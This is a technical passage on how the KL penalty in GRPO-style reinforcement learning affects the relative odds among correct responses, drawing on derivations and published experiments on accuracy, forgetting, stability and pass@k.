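Every success has its reference probability multiplied by β/(c − 1) and every failure by β/c. The odds among successes survive, as they do for any strictly convex f-divergence. Choosing c so that the total is 1 gives the success rate:

μ = ½ [ 1 − β + √( (1 − β)² + 4βp ) ].

Vojnovic and Yun obtain the same expression for groups of two, where normalization does not affect the coefficient, and a separate expression for very large groups. The table gives the resulting failure rates at β = 0.04.

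| p | Exact reverse KL penalty | K3 as a loss, no normalization | K3 as a loss, very large normalized groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 × 10^-11 | 2.0% | 0.04% |
| 0.001 | 1.4 × 10^-8 | 4.0% | 0.16% |
| 10^-12 | 93% | 4.0% | 0.16% |

With p = 0.5 and normalized groups of 64, the failure rate is about 0.26%.

A forward KL penalty stops the policy from nearly eliminating common failures but only lightly penalizes making a rare success common. The ideal policy's success rate therefore stays above 1 − β for any nonzero p. Reverse KL has the opposite pattern because its e^(1/β) limit keeps the ideal policy close to the reference on very hard prompts. Forward KL has no such limit, so only the 1/p bound restricts how much training can multiply a harm.

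Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on competition mathematics with β = 0.001, and K3 gave about the same reward as the correct gradient at each level of divergence. They suggest that the two directions of KL nearly coincide when the policy stays close to the reference. The choice mattered much more when they trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one using only the KL penalty. The correct gradient steadily reduced the divergence, while K3 made little progress.

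### What changes when the penalty applies to each token

GRPO computes K3 separately for each token, so the average gradient pulls each next-token distribution toward the reference's at prefixes sampled from the current policy. Tang and Munos point out that this isn't the gradient of KL(π_ref || π) for whole responses, which would use prefixes sampled from the reference. GRPO's gradient also leaves out how an early token affects the penalties on later ones.

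This can change the odds among successes. In the earlier two-token example, a response passes if it ends in X, and the reference starts with A 80% of the time although X follows A only 10% of the time and B 60%. If every prefix has its own adjustable probabilities, GRPO's updates balance when

π(a | prefix) = β π_ref(a | prefix) / (c − Q(a)),

where Q(a) is the trained policy's own chance of success after token a and c is a separate constant for each prefix. At β = 0.04, the policy writes X after A 96.4% of the time and X after B 98.4%. Since A is now almost as good as B, the policy keeps choosing it 69% of the time. AX ends up 2.2 times as likely as BX, although the reference makes it only two-thirds as likely. The conditioned reference would start with A only 40% of the time, and lowering β further barely changes the 69%.

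The conditioned reference puts less probability on A because reaching X after A requires a large departure from the reference at the second token. A penalty that leaves out later tokens doesn't count that departure against A. Replacing K3 with K2 at each token corrects the direction of the divergence but not this omission, so A would stay at about 80%. Subtracting the log-ratio from the reward at each token, as PPO implementations usually do, corrects the omission because the return after an early token then includes all later penalties.

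The whole-response formula is therefore exact only for one-token responses. For longer responses, even an optimizer that minimized GRPO's usual loss exactly would distort the reference policy's proportions wherever success depends on several choices in sequence.

### Gradient ascent with β = 0

Without the KL term, Dymetman's degeneracy returns: every policy that never fails scores 1. Which one training finds depends on how the updates move.

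Suppose the policy is a table with one adjustable number for each response, a logit θ(y), and π(y) is proportional to exp(θ(y)). The slope of the success rate with respect to θ(y) is π(y)(r(y) − μ), so plain gradient ascent raises the logit of a success at the rate π(y)(1 − μ). The log-odds of one success a over another success b are θ(a) − θ(b), and they change at the rate

(π(a) − π(b)) (1 − μ).

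The more likely successful response gains probability relative to the less likely one, even though both earn the same reward. In the toy case with five responses, the log-odds of y2 over y1 initially rise at (0.22 − 0.10) × 0.5 = 0.06 per unit of training time.

This drift ends in complete collapse onto the likeliest success. For every success, exp(−θ) falls at the same rate, (1 − μ)/Σ exp(θ), so the differences between these values stay constant. The likeliest success has the smallest value. As μ approaches 1, that value approaches zero, so the response's weight, exp(θ), grows without limit while the weights of the other successes stay finite. The table shows the toy case along this path.

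| μ | y1, share of successes | y2, share of successes | y3, share of successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (reference) | 20% | 44% | 36% |
| 0.9 | 11% | 57% | 32% |
| 0.99 | 4% | 79% | 17% |
| 0.999 | 1% | 94% | 5% |

The calculation uses exact gradients and a policy that can represent any distribution, so neither sampling noise nor a limited network causes the result. The result agrees with Dymetman's finding that exact gradient ascent can collapse at small β even when the policy class contains the reference policy conditioned on success.

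Dividing by σ speeds up the movement on a prompt without changing its path, but it changes how much each prompt counts. The total push on the logits of successes is μ(1 − μ) without the division and √(μ(1 − μ)) with it. With the division, a prompt with μ = 0.01 receives about a fifth of the push that a prompt with μ = 0.5 receives, instead of about a 25th.

Natural gradient ascent measures step size by the change in the policy's distribution rather than in its logits. In the table of logits, it raises the log-odds of every success over every failure at the same rate, regardless of their probabilities. The log-odds of y2 over y1 stay constant. After time t, the policy is proportional to π_ref(y) exp(t r(y)), which is the tilted policy with β = 1/t. Natural gradient ascent therefore converges to the conditioned reference without a KL term.

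A table with one logit per complete response would hardly drift, because any one long response is so unlikely that π(a) − π(b) is nearly zero. A language model has no such separate logits, and its drift matters at branches where a few options have large probabilities, such as the choice of a method. If options a and b at a branch both succeed with probability Q, and the average success probability over all options is V, plain gradient ascent on the branch's logits changes their log-odds at a rate proportional to (π(a) − π(b))(Q − V). The more likely of the two gains on the other while worse options are still losing probability, and the drift stops once all the remaining options are equally good.

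### Exact proximal steps and reference resets

Another way to keep the proportions is to make every step a small KL-regularized problem of its own. A proximal step maximizes E[r] − (1/η) KL(π || π_old), where π_old is the current policy and η sets the size of the step. Its solution is the tilted policy with π_old as the reference:

π_new(y) ∝ π_old(y) exp(η r(y)).

As with repeated rounds of training, the exponential weights multiply, so K such steps from π_ref give

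π_K(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(Kη r(y)).

This is exactly the optimum for a KL penalty toward the original reference with β = 1/(Kη). For example, 25 steps with η = 1 give the optimal policy for β = 0.04, though no step refers to the original reference. With exact steps, the KL term is unnecessary, and a developer who wants a moderate β can stop early instead.

*Target Policy Optimization* (Kaddour, 2026) applies this idea to a group of sampled responses. The method multiplies each response's current probability by the exponential of its standardized reward, normalizes within the group, and trains the policy to match the result. In a group of eight responses with two successes, the target multiplies the odds of each success over each failure by about ten and leaves the odds between the two successes unchanged.

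The first gradient step toward this target still raises the likelier success more, because the push on each sampled response is its target probability minus its current one. The policy returns to the original odds only if training continues until it matches the target. Kaddour's tabular and sequence-reversal tests each have one correct answer per prompt, so they show how well the method finds successes but not whether it preserves variety among them.

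Resetting the reference during ordinary training resembles taking a series of large proximal steps. Ackermann and colleagues note that, for the exact optimum, resets only divide β by the number of rounds. Resets have a larger effect than this when K3 is used as a loss on whole responses without normalization. At β = 0.04, the ideal failure rate then falls from 50% in the reference to 2.0% after one round and 0.08% after two.

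Ackermann and colleagues tested whether resets do more than this. They trained models to summarize Reddit posts and judged the summaries with a larger reward model, which also supplied the preferences for training. The table shows how often each model's summaries beat the reference summaries.

| Model | Fixed reference | Reference resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
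| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |

For Pythia 1B, no value of β matched the resets, which suggests that resets do more than weaken the KL penalty. Ackermann and colleagues attribute the benefit to how training proceeds after each reset. The gradient became large, then shrank once the reward leveled off. As it shrank, the reward model became more accurate on the policy's outputs, and small parameter changes lowered the reward less.

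Resets don't help on every task. On general instructions, they did better than a fixed reference by half a percentage point at 0.5 billion parameters, but worse by half a point at 1.5 billion and by 3.6 points at 3 billion. Two procedures with the same exact optimum can therefore produce quite different models. Because all of these runs used learned, graded rewards, they don't show how resets affect the odds among equally rewarded successes.

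### How far RL's Razor reaches

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal argue in *RL's Razor* (2025) that reinforcement learning keeps a policy close to its starting point even without a KL term. They say that training on the policy's own samples favors the solution to a new task that has the smallest KL divergence from the original model. If that were exactly true, GRPO would reach the conditioned reference even with β = 0.

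In the paper's theoretical argument, training alternates between two operations. The first conditions the current policy on success, which gives the closest distribution that never fails. The second finds the policy that best fits this distribution among those the network can represent. According to the paper's theorem, policy gradient training converges to the representable, fully successful policy closest to the starting policy, provided that the family of policies is convex and some regularity conditions hold.

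In the table of logits, one complete round of these operations gives the conditioned reference. Plain gradient ascent follows the gradient of the fit but recomputes the target before the fit is complete, and the most likely successful response gains a little probability each time. In the toy case, it ends up always returning y2, at a divergence of 1.51 nats from the reference instead of 0.69. The argument therefore covers exact proximal steps and natural gradients, but not plain gradient ascent in general. Convexity is also a strong requirement, because the network must be able to represent any mixture of two policies that it can represent.

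The experiments support a weaker claim. Shenfeld and colleagues used GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward and no KL term to train Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. Performance on unrelated benchmarks barely changed as the models learned, whereas supervised fine-tuning on the same prompts lowered it substantially.

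A smaller experiment tested the explanation. A network was shown a handwritten digit and had to answer with any digit of the same parity. Supervised training on arbitrary correct labels made the network forget how to classify clothing, which it had learned earlier, much faster than reinforcement learning did. Across both methods, forward KL to the starting policy, measured on the new task, accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 71% for the language models.

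Shenfeld and colleagues then computed the correct labels with the smallest KL divergence from the original network, which amounts to conditioning it on success. Supervised training on these labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. This is good evidence that staying close to the original network matters more than the choice of algorithm. It also shows that reinforcement learning had not reached the closest solution.

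The toy case gives the same ranking. At a success rate of 99%, the smallest possible divergence from the reference is 0.64 nats, while plain gradient ascent reaches 0.91 and supervised training on y1 alone approaches 2.30. A policy trained by reinforcement learning can stay closer to its starting point than one trained on answers from another source, and still lose much of the variety in its own answers.

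In a comparison of four training methods, training only on the policy's own correct answers behaved like GRPO, while an offline method that also used incorrect answers from another model behaved like supervised fine-tuning. The advantage therefore seems to come more from learning from the policy's own samples than from learning from failures. Training on its own samples limits how far the policy moves, but it doesn't ensure that all successes gain probability in proportion.

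### Prompts that the policy nearly always solves

As a policy's success rate on a prompt approaches 100%, most groups contain only correct answers and so provide no reward signal. At a success rate of 99%, 92% of groups of eight are all correct, and at 99.9%, 99% are.

With the KL term, the penalty still acts on these groups. In the table of logits, K3 changes each θ(y) at an average rate of β(π_ref(y) − π(y)). For the earlier policy, which returns y3 88% of the time, y1 and y2 5% each, and each failure 1%, the penalty lowers the logit of y3 at a rate of 0.70β and raises those of y2 at 0.17β, y1 at 0.05β, and each failure at 0.24β. It raises the failures faster than y1 and y2 because it pulls toward the full reference rather than the reference conditioned on success. As failures return, mixed groups become more common and the reward pushes the failures down again. Meanwhile, the proportions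 among successes move back toward the reference's.

Adding the reward's effect gives the total rate of change in the log-odds of success a over success b, without normalization:

(π(a) − π(b)) (1 − μ) − β [ (π(a) − π(b)) − (π_ref(a) − π_ref(b)) ].

The reward term widens the lead in proportion to the failure rate, and the penalty term narrows it in proportion to β. The penalty therefore has the larger effect on the current gap only when the failure rate is below β. For y3 over y2 in this policy, the reward adds 0.017 and the penalty subtracts 0.035 at β = 0.04, so the collapse reverses. At β = 0.001, the penalty subtracts only 0.0009 and the collapse continues. With GRPO's normalization and very large groups, the failure rate has to fall below about β², or 0.16% at β = 0.04, before the penalty outweighs the reward.

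A run with a small β may therefore lose most of its variety early, while failures are still common, and recover it only after a long time near the maximum success rate. The exact optimum describes only where such a run would eventually settle, not how its variety changes before then.

With β = 0, an all-correct group contributes nothing to the update, whether its responses are varied or identical. A policy that has already narrowed to y3 stays there. Occasional mixed groups still change the policy. When one of eight responses fails, each success receives an advantage of +0.38 and the failure receives −2.65. Only the successes sampled in that group gain, so the proportions among successes change randomly, and on average the most common success gains.

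Updates from other prompts can also move the policy, because all prompts share the network's parameters. If one method earns more reward on those prompts, the model may start using it more often on the solved prompt too. As long as its responses still pass, the reward on that prompt does not counteract the change.

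## Measured effects of dropping the KL term

These update rules don't ensure that training with β = 0 ends near the reference policy conditioned on success. Many developers set β to zero anyway, and their models reach high accuracy. To measure what is lost, one would have to change only β, and few published experiments do that.

### Who dropped the term, and why

Two papers from March 2025 helped make dropping the KL penalty common. In *DAPO*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues removed it because a model that learns long chains of reasoning moves far from its starting point, and they saw no need to restrict that movement. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues introduced a GRPO variant called Dr. GRPO and argued that a rule-based verifier stays accurate however far the policy moves, and that dropping the reference model saves memory and computation. In *On-Policy Supervised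 Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) apply the verifier argument to training that shortens a model's reasoning. A program can check both correctness and length, so the penalty isn't needed to guard against an unreliable reward model and may hold the policy back.

The argument that the KL term should be dropped because the policy must move far from the reference is at odds with the theory, since conditioning the reference on success never moves it far. A reference that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts could become perfect at a divergence of 6.9 nats, for a penalty of 0.28 units of reward at β = 0.04 and 0.007 at β = 0.001. A new style of reasoning produces a much larger divergence. If it adds an average of 0.05 nats per token, the divergence over a 10,000-token response is 500 nats, and the penalty is 0.5 even at β = 0.001, half the reward for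 a success.

Yu and colleagues may still be right about what training needs, because a network may be unable to represent the reference policy conditioned on success, and it can succeed more often by writing out more reasoning. But a developer who drops the KL penalty for this reason accepts a policy much farther from the reference than success alone requires.

The argument about verifiers covers only one purpose of the KL penalty. Even a perfect verifier gives all correct responses the same reward, and it tests only the abilities that the training prompts use.

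Dropping the KL term saves a moderate amount of memory. A 7-billion-parameter reference takes about 14 GB in a 16-bit format, while the model in training typically needs about 112 GB for its weights, gradients and optimizer state. Dropping the term also avoids running the reference once on every sampled response. Developers who use LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed, can recover the reference by switching the matrices off, so they need no second copy. Zhao and colleagues report halving GPU memory, but their method also makes several other changes.

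Published settings for the KL coefficient β vary. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with β = 0.001 and replaced the reference with the current policy every 400 steps. Mistral's Magistral and the Allen Institute's Olmo 3 dropped the penalty. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) kept it and periodically reset the reference policy. The paper argued that the case for removing the penalty applies mainly to base models, whereas its own runs started from a model that had already learned to reason. DeepSeek's report on V3.2 recommends different strengths for different domains, with a weak penalty or none for mathematics. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) uses β = 0 by default and β = 0.005 as the alternative.

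Some developers change the KL penalty during training. *APO* (Hong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes two examples for models that handle images as well as text. MM-Eureka trains general reasoning without the penalty and adds it in a later stage on specialized data, while OThink-MR1 gradually strengthens the penalty.

### Accuracy and speed of learning

Hong and colleagues provide one of the clearer comparisons. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct, a small vision-language model, on 20,000 problems ranging from geometry and tables to science questions, sampling eight responses to each. The table shows accuracy on two visual mathematics benchmarks, MathVista and MathVerse, and on four of MathVista's categories.

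| Model | Textbook questions | Arithmetic | Statistics | Visual questions | MathVista | MathVerse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 60.1 | 51.0 | 73.8 | 47.5 | 57.8 | 35.0 |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 58.9 | 61.8 | 78.1 | 54.7 | 64.1 | 38.9 |
| GRPO, KL penalty | 58.2 | 61.7 | 69.4 | 55.3 | 60.5 | 37.5 |
| GRPO, adaptive KL penalty | 65.2 | 60.9 | 80.1 | 54.2 | 66.1 | 40.1 |

The model gained 6.3 points on MathVista without the KL penalty and 2.7 with it. The two runs differ by less than a point in three of the four categories. The gap is much larger in the fourth, statistics, where the model trained with the penalty did worse than the starting model. If the penalty only slowed learning, the arithmetic score should have been lower too. Hong and colleagues don't state β, and they give one score per setting, so the gap could partly reflect variation between runs.

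The ranking also depends on when training stops. Accuracy rose quickly without the penalty but later declined, while with the penalty it rose slowly and kept rising. The table's 66.1 for the adaptive penalty equals the highest accuracy that method reached during training, so the scores appear to come from each run's best checkpoint, which would leave the later decline out of the table.

The adaptive penalty weakens β on hard problems. For each correct response, it multiplies β by 1 − exp(e(d − 1)), where d is the fraction of the group that failed. In a group of eight, a correct response keeps 74% of the penalty when half the group fails and 29% when it is the only success. This version beat both a fixed penalty and no penalty, which suggests that the harm from the fixed penalty came from problems where the reference rarely succeeds. Because all correct responses in a group receive the same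 multiplier, the optimum still preserves the odds among successes in the idealized case where the penalty applies to whole responses.

In *iGRPO*, Hatamizadeh, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2026) found that dropping the KL term had almost no effect on accuracy. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B for one epoch on 7,500 mathematics problems, using a variant of GRPO that shows the model its own best draft before it writes the responses used for the update. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 69.87% with a KL coefficient of β = 0, 70.23% at 0.0001, 69.31% at 0.001 and 69.91% at 0.01. These differences are under a percentage point, and accuracy does not steadily rise or fall with β. They chose β = 0 because it was simpler and used fewer computing resources.

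That experiment could not have shown a small penalty holding back much improvement, because training at β = 0 raised accuracy by only about two points. That gain is measured from 67.8%, the average of the six scores listed for the starting model, although the paper gives the average as 61.93%.

Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, also saw no noticeable effect from dropping the KL penalty when they trained Qwen3 models to play Twenty Questions. They rewarded the models for guessing the secret word and for asking questions that raised the models' own probability of that word. The success curves looked alike with and without the penalty, but they cover only the training words. They also used LoRA, which itself limits how far a policy can move.

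The KL penalty reduced accuracy more in two experiments described earlier. It lowered the accuracy of Ackermann and colleagues' smallest model on grade-school mathematics with a rule-based reward, and a coefficient of β = 0.1 lowered pass@1 by about nine points in the formal-proof experiments of *Whatever Remains Must Be True*. Dropping the penalty can thus raise accuracy, sometimes considerably, but Hatamizadeh and colleagues found no clear gain from dropping a penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 or less.

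### Retention of other abilities

On general image-and-text benchmarks, by contrast, Hong and colleagues found that the model trained with the penalty consistently did better than the one trained without it. They attribute both this gap and the later decline on MathVista to the policy forgetting knowledge that its reasoning depends on as it keeps changing without a penalty. Their complete method, which combines the adaptive penalty with a penalty on long wrong answers, raised the starting model's score from 54.1 to 61.3 on MMStar and from 47.6 to 48.9 on MMMU, so training on reasoning need not damage general ability.

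In other experiments, models trained without a KL term forgot little. In *RL's Razor*, GRPO with β = 0 barely changed performance on unrelated benchmarks. Hatamizadeh and colleagues trained OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B on mathematics with β = 0, and its scores rose by 1.84 points on GPQA and 0.91 on MMLU-Pro, two tests of broader knowledge.

A KL penalty doesn't reliably prevent forgetting. In *The Choice of Divergence*, a Llama model trained on database queries lost more of its mathematical ability with a reverse KL penalty than with plain GRPO.

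One possible explanation is that the penalty directly keeps the policy's answers close to the reference's only on the training prompts, and anything it preserves elsewhere is a side effect of shared parameters. The problems Hong and colleagues used included general visual tasks, so the penalty directly protected behavior similar to what the general benchmarks measure. Database queries have little in common with competition mathematics. If this is right, developers who want to retain an ability should apply the penalty to prompts that use it. Those prompts would need no verifier, because the penalty compares the policy with the reference whether or not an answer is correct.

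### Stability under sparse reward

The largest effect comes from a two-layer transformer that Kaddour trained from scratch to output a transformed copy of a binary sequence, such as its reversal. The model received a reward only if every token was right. GRPO used eight responses per prompt. The table shows the share of sequences with any error after training.

| Sequence length | GRPO, β = 0.04 | GRPO, β = 0 |
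|---|---|---|
| 7 | 14.5% | 66.6% |
| 8 | 27.6% | 92.5% |
| 9 | 30.0% | over 95% |
| 10 | 50.4% | over 95% |

Random guessing gets a sequence of length 8 right once in 256 attempts, so about 97% of groups have no successes at the start of training. In a batch of 100 prompts, only about three groups provide any reward signal. Kaddour reports that without the KL penalty, error rose during training.

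Kaddour penalized divergence from the policy that had generated the current batch, because a model trained from scratch has no useful reference. The theory of conditioning instead uses divergence from the reference policy. At the first update on each batch, the current policy is identical to the one that generated the batch, so Kaddour's penalty has no gradient. When the algorithm reuses the batch for further updates, the penalty keeps the policy close to that earlier one.

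Two further tests suggest that the KL term matters here mainly because it makes reusing old samples safer. In runs with 32 responses per prompt, Kaddour removed every group in which all responses earned the same reward. Such groups contribute only through the KL penalty, and removing them raised the error from 6.3% to 29.7%. Kaddour also varied the number of passes over each batch. With a single pass, where the penalty should do almost nothing, the error was only 4.3%.

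Even this is uncertain, because the error fell from 37.6% with two passes to 6.3% with four and 1.1% with sixteen. Changing the number of passes, which is unrelated to the penalty, moved the error about as much as removing the penalty did, so an ablation at a single setting could easily mislead.

A developer could keep a penalty toward the latest policy and still drop the one toward the original model. If each step is solved exactly, the penalty toward the latest policy leaves the relative odds of successful outputs unchanged, as derived earlier for proximal steps, but it doesn't limit how far the policy moves in total. Kaddour's result is evidence for limiting the size of each update. It doesn't show that a fixed reference makes training more stable, although Hong and colleagues found that accuracy fluctuated less between checkpoints with their KL penalty.

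### Pass@k and the base model

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen et al., 2025) compares base models with their verifier-trained versions on mathematics, code and visual reasoning. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models solved more of the problems when given many attempts, often hundreds. The paper concludes that the trained models mostly produce solutions the base models could already produce, and that training narrows the set of problems a model can solve.

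The conclusion that training finds existing solutions is consistent with conditioning the reference policy on success, since the conditioned policy can't produce anything the reference can't. Conditioning doesn't explain the narrowing, because the ideal policy's pass@k never falls below the reference's on a training prompt. Poor generalization to new problems can't fully explain the narrowing either, because Yue and colleagues saw pass@256 fall on the training problems too.

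Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) questioned what pass@k measures at large k, because a model can reach a correct final answer by faulty reasoning. A model that guesses the right answer to a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of at least one success in 256 attempts. When they also required correct reasoning, the trained models outperformed their base models. Conditioning on a correct final answer would preserve lucky guesses along with sound solutions, so a policy that lost only the guesses would be better than the conditioned reference despite having a lower pass@k.

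*ProRL* disputed the conclusion with longer training on more varied tasks. The trained model succeeded on some tasks that the starting model failed however many samples it drew. The gains were largest where the starting model was weakest, and coverage still shrank on some mathematics problems. These runs kept a KL penalty but also reset the reference policy and used several techniques from *DAPO*, so they don't show what the penalty contributed.

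In some more recent results, training did not reduce coverage. Auzina and colleagues trained models to play Twenty Questions, and the trained models had higher pass@k than the fine-tuned models they started from at every k up to 128. Ordinary GRPO also improved coverage, raising the 4-billion-parameter model's average success from 13.3% to 24.4% and its pass@8 from 36.9% to 59.1%. The starting models were weak at the game, so they had much room to improve.

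Zhao and colleagues dropped both the KL term and the division by the standard deviation, and trained only on the policy's own responses that were correct and short enough. Training made a 1.5-billion-parameter model's responses about 80% shorter, while the share of problems it solved at least once in several attempts went from 73.5% to 73.6%. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the share rose from 84.6% to 85.7%. With only several attempts per problem, this test could miss a narrowing that appears only after hundreds of attempts.

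Training without a KL term can therefore preserve coverage, at least for small k. Where coverage does fall, the formal-proof experiments suggest that a strong penalty helps, since GRPO kept the starting model's pass@256 at β = 0.1 and lost several points at β = 0. But pass@1 was also lower with the penalty, so it may have preserved coverage just by limiting how much the model learned.

When accuracy is about the same with and without a KL penalty, the penalty's measured effect on pass@k varies. Yue and colleagues added a penalty with β = 0.001 and got about the same pass@1 as without it but a lower pass@128. In *The Choice of Divergence*, a reverse KL penalty raised pass@16 on the Bird database problems at about the same accuracy, but made no difference to it on the Spider problems.

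The earlier calculation for gradient ascent predicts that a penalty with β = 0.001 would do little to prevent a loss of coverage, because the penalty starts to close the gap between two correct answers only once fewer than one response in a thousand fails. The calculation doesn't explain why the penalty would make the loss worse, though a difference between single runs may be only noise.

### Why pass@k can't settle the question

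For one prompt, pass@k depends only on the policy's success probability μ. The toy policy that returns y3 88% of the time has μ = 0.98, so its pass@k is higher than the reference's at every k, even though it rarely returns the other two correct answers. A benchmark's average pass@k depends only on the distribution of success rates across problems.

Suppose one model solves each of ten problems 70% of the time, and another always solves seven of them and never the other three. Both have a pass@1 of 70%, but pass@8 is 99.99% for the first model and 70% for the second. We can infer from a gap like this that the second model fails completely on some problems, but not whether either model gives varied answers to the problems it can solve.

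Hatamizadeh and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model at β = 0, and its success rate was uneven across problems. On the 30 problems of the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, its pass@1 was 66.0% and its pass@8 was 86.7%, or 26 problems. It needed 256 attempts per problem to reach 29. If it had solved every problem at the same rate, eight attempts would have been enough for nearly all of them.

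Diversity and pass@k are related indirectly. If a model drops a method that rarely works on most problems but is the only one that works on a few, its success rate on those few falls to near zero. Pass@k would then fall, but only on those problems.

A fall in entropy can't by itself show whether a policy has lost wrong answers or right ones. Hatamizadeh and colleagues measured the average entropy of the next-token distribution during GRPO at β = 0. It fell from 2.45 nats to 0.60 in the first tenth of training and to 0.42 by 30%, then stayed flat. They ran no comparison with a KL penalty. Conditioning on success would also lower entropy somewhat, because removing failures removes the variety among them. In the toy case, conditioning lowers the reference's entropy from 1.57 nats to 1.05 without changing the odds among correct answers.

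### How to measure the odds among correct answers

Most of the published comparisons change several things at once. *DAPO*, as Hatamizadeh and colleagues describe it, combines new clipping limits with dynamic sampling and changes to the reward. Dynamic sampling discards groups in which every response succeeds or every response fails. Only the KL penalty would act on those groups, so the effect of dynamic sampling overlaps with that of β. When the success rate is near its maximum, even a run with a KL term therefore loses most of the updates that could restore variety. The adaptive method of Hong and colleagues also discards all-correct groups.

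A cleaner experiment would train copies of one model that differ only in β, with values such as 0, 0.001 and 0.04. It would use the same prompts, clipping, filtering and number of updates per batch for every copy, and repeat each run with several random seeds. It would then compare checkpoints with the same success rate on each prompt, because at the same training step an apparent loss of variety could be due to a difference in learning speed.

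For each of a set of training prompts, one would draw many responses from the reference and keep those that pass. These are exact samples from the conditioned reference. If a trained policy has success rate μ and keeps the reference's proportions, then for every successful response

log π(y) − log π_ref(y) = log(μ/p).

Both models can compute these log-probabilities, so nobody has to judge which answers count as different. The average shortfall from this value over the reference's successes is the forward KL divergence between the two distributions over correct responses:

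KL(S || π_S) = E_S[ log π_ref(y) − log π(y) ] + log(μ/p),

where S is the conditioned reference and π_S is the trained policy restricted to its successes. For the toy policy that mostly returns y3, the log-ratios are −0.69, −1.48 and +1.59 for the three successes, when all should equal +0.67. The divergence is 0.89 nats. For a policy that keeps the proportions it would be zero, whatever its success rate. The samples have to come from the reference, because samples from the trained policy would contain almost no examples of what it had stopped producing.

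For long responses, this divergence would include every small change of wording, so a model that had become slightly more formal could score worse than one that had dropped a whole method of proof. One would therefore also sort the correct responses by approach, such as the algorithm a program uses or the earlier theorems a proof cites, and compare each approach's share under the two models. Sorting discards information and so cannot increase the divergence, so any difference in the true shares is a real departure from the conditioned reference.

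The measurement is practical only on easy and moderately hard prompts, because harder ones require too many samples from the reference. With 400 successes from each model, a fall in one approach's share from 10% to 5% would be about 2.7 standard errors. Collecting 400 successes from the reference would take about 1,600 attempts per prompt if it succeeds a quarter of the time, and about 400,000 if it succeeds one time in a thousand.

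The theorem counts in *Whatever Remains Must Be True* come closest to this. Proofs drew on a narrower range of earlier theorems after GRPO without a KL penalty, but the paper summarizes variety with an entropy and doesn't compare each theorem's share with its share among the reference's successful proofs. The runs with and without the penalty also differed in success rate, so the counts can't separate the effect of β from that of a higher success rate.
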